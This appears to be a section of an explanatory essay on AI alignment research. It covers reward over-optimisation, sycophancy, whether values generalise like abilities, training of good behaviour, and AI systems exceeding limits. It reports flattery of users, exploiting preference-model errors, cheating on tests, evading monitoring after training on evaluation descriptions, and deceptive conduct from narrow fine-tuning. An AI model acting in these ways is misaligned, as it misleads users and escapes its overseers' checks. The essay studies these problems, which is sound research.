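If over-optimisation comes from errors in the preference model, training it on more comparisons should help. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean formula for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, in its revised version of September 2026, proposes one:

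gain in true reward ∝ √min(log M, K)

The smaller of log M and K limits the gain, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the preference model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

The formula comes from a simplified model in which the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve. A perfect judge of quality who chose the best of N answers would gain at most √(2 log N) standard deviations. A preference model has less information, because the M comparisons it is trained on involve at most 2M different answers and, in the simplified model, reveal nothing about any others. So it can't do better than choosing the best answer in its training data that suits the question.

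This suggests that, as a rough rule, developers should let K grow in step with log M. Allowing less divergence wastes information from the comparisons, while allowing more may let the chatbot exploit the preference model's errors. For best-of-N sampling with large N, KL is about log N − 1, so a developer with ten times as many comparisons could choose from roughly ten times as many answers. The theory gives only upper and lower limits on the gain, so the rule gives no exact number.

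The researchers tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter rater as the gold model. Each proxy had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest true reward closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a formula based on M itself.

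Adding comparisons therefore helps less and less, and is a slow way to fix a preference model's errors. Under the fitted formula, another 500-fold increase, from 300,000 to 150 million, would add only about three quarters as much as the increase from 600 to 300,000. Training on more forum votes made the WorldPM models steadily better at spotting flawed answers, which should delay over-optimisation but not prevent it.

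The exact shape of the curve is less certain than these figures suggest. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on log M without the square root explained 99.0% of the variation, and with noisy choices it fit slightly better than the proposed formula. Without the square root, the second 500-fold increase would add as much as the first. The square root had a clearer advantage with the two larger proxies when the choices contained no noise.

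The researchers gave the proxies more comparisons by adding questions, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two questions and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement probably came from this variety, and a developer who collected more comparisons on the same few questions might gain much less. The experiments also used an artificial rater and selected answers without training the chatbot, so the researchers recommend testing the formula with human preferences and actual training.

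### Telling people what they want to hear

In over-optimisation, the preference model is wrong about what people want. A system can also fail people while accurately predicting what they will reward, as in sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. A system needs a good model of the user to do this well.

Suppose a chatbot answers yes-or-no questions on which each user already has an opinion, and users are right half the time. A rater gives three points to an answer that agrees with the user and two points to one that is true. A chatbot that always tells the truth earns two points each time, plus three points on the half of the questions where the user is right:

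2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5

A flatterer guesses the user's opinion and repeats it. Its answers are true half the time, so if it guesses correctly with probability a, it earns 3a + 1 points. If it guesses correctly 60% of the time, it earns 2.8 points, which is less than it would earn by answering honestly, but at 90% it earns 3.7, which is more.

In this example, training would favour honesty if the chatbot guessed users' opinions with less than 83% accuracy, and flattery if it guessed them more accurately, even though the raters and their standards stay the same. A better model of the user therefore cuts the share of true answers from 100% to 50%. Someone who had studied only chatbots that were bad at guessing opinions would have predicted that better ones would be honest too.

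Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's views back. They described the user to models with up to 52 billion parameters and then asked a disputed question. The models showed this tendency before any training on human comparisons, and that training did not remove it. People often talk to others who agree with them, so a pretrained model that predicts agreement may simply be predicting text well rather than flattering the user. This becomes a problem when developers turn that model into an assistant and users take its agreement as independent advice.

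In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. A user who gives a thumbs-up to praise for his business plan is expressing a real preference, but he may later wish the chatbot had pointed out the plan's flaw, so predicting thumbs-ups more accurately would not have solved this problem.

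More recent work suggests that developers can train against sycophancy in larger models too. In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents devise post-training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy. The best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger and outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. It also made models safer in an audit that used longer conversations. The trend that Perez and colleagues found is therefore not an inevitable effect of size. But such training can only remove flattery that the tests detect, and a system that models its users better may flatter them in ways that are harder to notice.

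### Why abilities may carry over better than values

Developers can't test a system in every situation it will meet, so it matters whether values learned in training carry over to new situations. Millidge expects values to carry over better than abilities do. The essay *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, written at the company Goodfire AI, argues the opposite.

Its main argument is that almost any training makes a system more capable, even when the training goes wrong. A model trained by mistake on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records still learns something useful. Even a system that cheats on a difficult test may become cleverer by working out how to cheat. Training doesn't favour good values in the same way, because every training environment contains errors that its designers missed, and a system that really cared about people would pass up some chances to exploit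 those errors. A system without those scruples would take the chances and reach a lower loss, so training would favour it.

The essay also argues that a capable system tends to correct flaws in its abilities but not flaws in its values. Suppose a model has learned from a quirk in its training data that logarithms usually begin with the digit 2. If it designs a bridge on this basis and the bridge fails in a simulation, it can trace the failure back to the wrong logarithm. Now suppose a model has learned to want to be nice to people but also to make them depend on it. If it notices the second desire, it won't find a similar failure that reveals the desire to be a mistake. Whether it tries to change depends on what it already wants. Similarly, people who know that evolution gave them a desire for sex because it led to children still use condoms.

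This argument applies closely to preference modelling. If a system predicts that Tom will take the whisky and he takes the pen, his choice shows that the prediction was wrong. But if the system predicts his choice correctly and doesn't care whether he gets what he wants, his choice does nothing to correct that indifference.

The contrast between abilities and values is not quite so sharp, because many abilities also lack a reliable test. Byrnes observes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that software can check a formal mathematical proof perfectly, but nobody has such a check for moral philosophy, military strategy or running a business. A system may therefore keep making mistakes about how to run a business for the same reason that it keeps a mistaken value.

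### What happens when developers train good behaviour

OpenAI has directly tested how far good behaviour carries over. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) had a language model write realistic conversations in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation tested one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and came with criteria for a good answer. In one example, a manager wants to update the software of 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. A good answer would be to suggest a safer way to impress the visitor, or to update only a few robots that are charging.

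The researchers then trained two models with the same amount of computation, one on only the usual training tasks and the other with 5% of those tasks replaced by the new conversations. They compared the models on 53 other tests of honesty, safety and helpful behaviour, designed by many different researchers. The model trained on the new conversations did better on 44 of the tests, and its scores were 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. It did significantly better, in the statistical sense, on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

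A second experiment was a harder test of whether the behaviour carried over, because the added conversations were all about health. The resulting model still improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of deception and cheating on programming tasks. This is hard to explain if the model had learned only to give good medical advice, and it counts against the claim that trained behaviour stays confined to the situations used in training.

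The result is less of a problem for the Goodfire essay, which warns that people who grade a system's behaviour will fail to recognise really good behaviour. If so, a system could learn to satisfy the graders in many situations and score better on tests that miss the same things. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a related problem, in which training models on descriptions of how evaluations work made them score as safer on benchmarks but also evade monitoring. The tests of cheating on programming tasks are stronger evidence of better conduct, because a program can often check whether a model has cheated.

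Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that good behaviour depends on broad traits that affect many situations. Across OpenAI's models, though, a model that did well on one test of good behaviour was only slightly more likely to do well on another. The average rank correlation between tests was about 0.11, which was higher than they would expect by chance. There may be several partly independent traits, in which case success on 44 tests would be weak evidence about a trait that none of them measured.

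Bad behaviour can generalise as widely as good behaviour. In earlier experiments, models trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, went on to give harmful advice and deceive people in unrelated situations. OpenAI found that a small amount of further training could reverse this, even with data unrelated to the original misbehaviour. This could help developers repair a model, but it also shows how little training it can take to change a model's conduct. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained their models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model that had practised good behaviour deteriorated less than the other, but the researchers say further work is needed to explain why.

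### Knowing what good behaviour is

Another OpenAI experiment, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), comes closer to separating knowledge from motive. Researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well, and a second copy on the same number of documents in which they behave badly. A third copy received neither set. All three then had the same training in reasoning, mathematics and programming, with no safety training.

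The copy trained on documents about good behaviour chose good actions most often on multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations. On more realistic conversations, it scored about the same on most tests as the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. All three had about the same average score when they had to carry out tasks. Training on documents about how a good AI system behaves seems to have taught the model to recognise good behaviour without making it behave much better.

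This result agrees with Byrnes's point that a system can have the right concept without acting on it. The researchers tried only one kind of document, about 340 million tokens, and suggest that a different mixture, or training on the documents earlier, might have a larger effect. Learning about good behaviour may also be more useful when later training rewards it. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that later training carried over better to new situations when models had first been taught the content of the document that describes how they should behave. *AI Safety at the Frontier* likewise reports that training carried over better when it taught models the reasons for good behaviour in varied settings.

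In the two OpenAI experiments, rewarding a model for behaving well had much broader effects than giving it stories about AI systems that behave well. This is only a rough comparison because the models and tests differed. It suggests that knowing what people want does not automatically give a system the extra component in Sotala's hypothesis, but that developers can produce at least some of the right behaviour with a modest amount of suitable training. It leaves open whether that behaviour comes from anything like care for people.

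*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that the answer may matter less than people think. Image classifiers recognise objects differently from us and can be fooled by altered pictures that would not fool a person, yet they may still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, a system might behave well because of a mix of strange drives, and a more powerful system with a similar mix might behave equally well. This argument is reasonable for ordinary situations, but less reassuring when something searches for the system's errors, as a forger does, or as happens when a chatbot is optimised for a preference model's score.

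### Misreading a limit or disregarding it

Suppose a developer tests a capable model and finds that it does not reliably stay within the limits on what it may do. Those limits are the developer's preferences, so staying within them is one way of acting on what people want.

When a system exceeds the limits its developer set, its behaviour alone may not show whether it misunderstood them or disregarded them. Similarly, a plumber who comes to fix a tap and also replaces the boiler may have misunderstood the customer, or he may have known she wanted only the tap fixed but thought the boiler needed replacing. A better model of the developer's preferences should help if the system misunderstood its limits, but not if it understood them and went ahead anyway.
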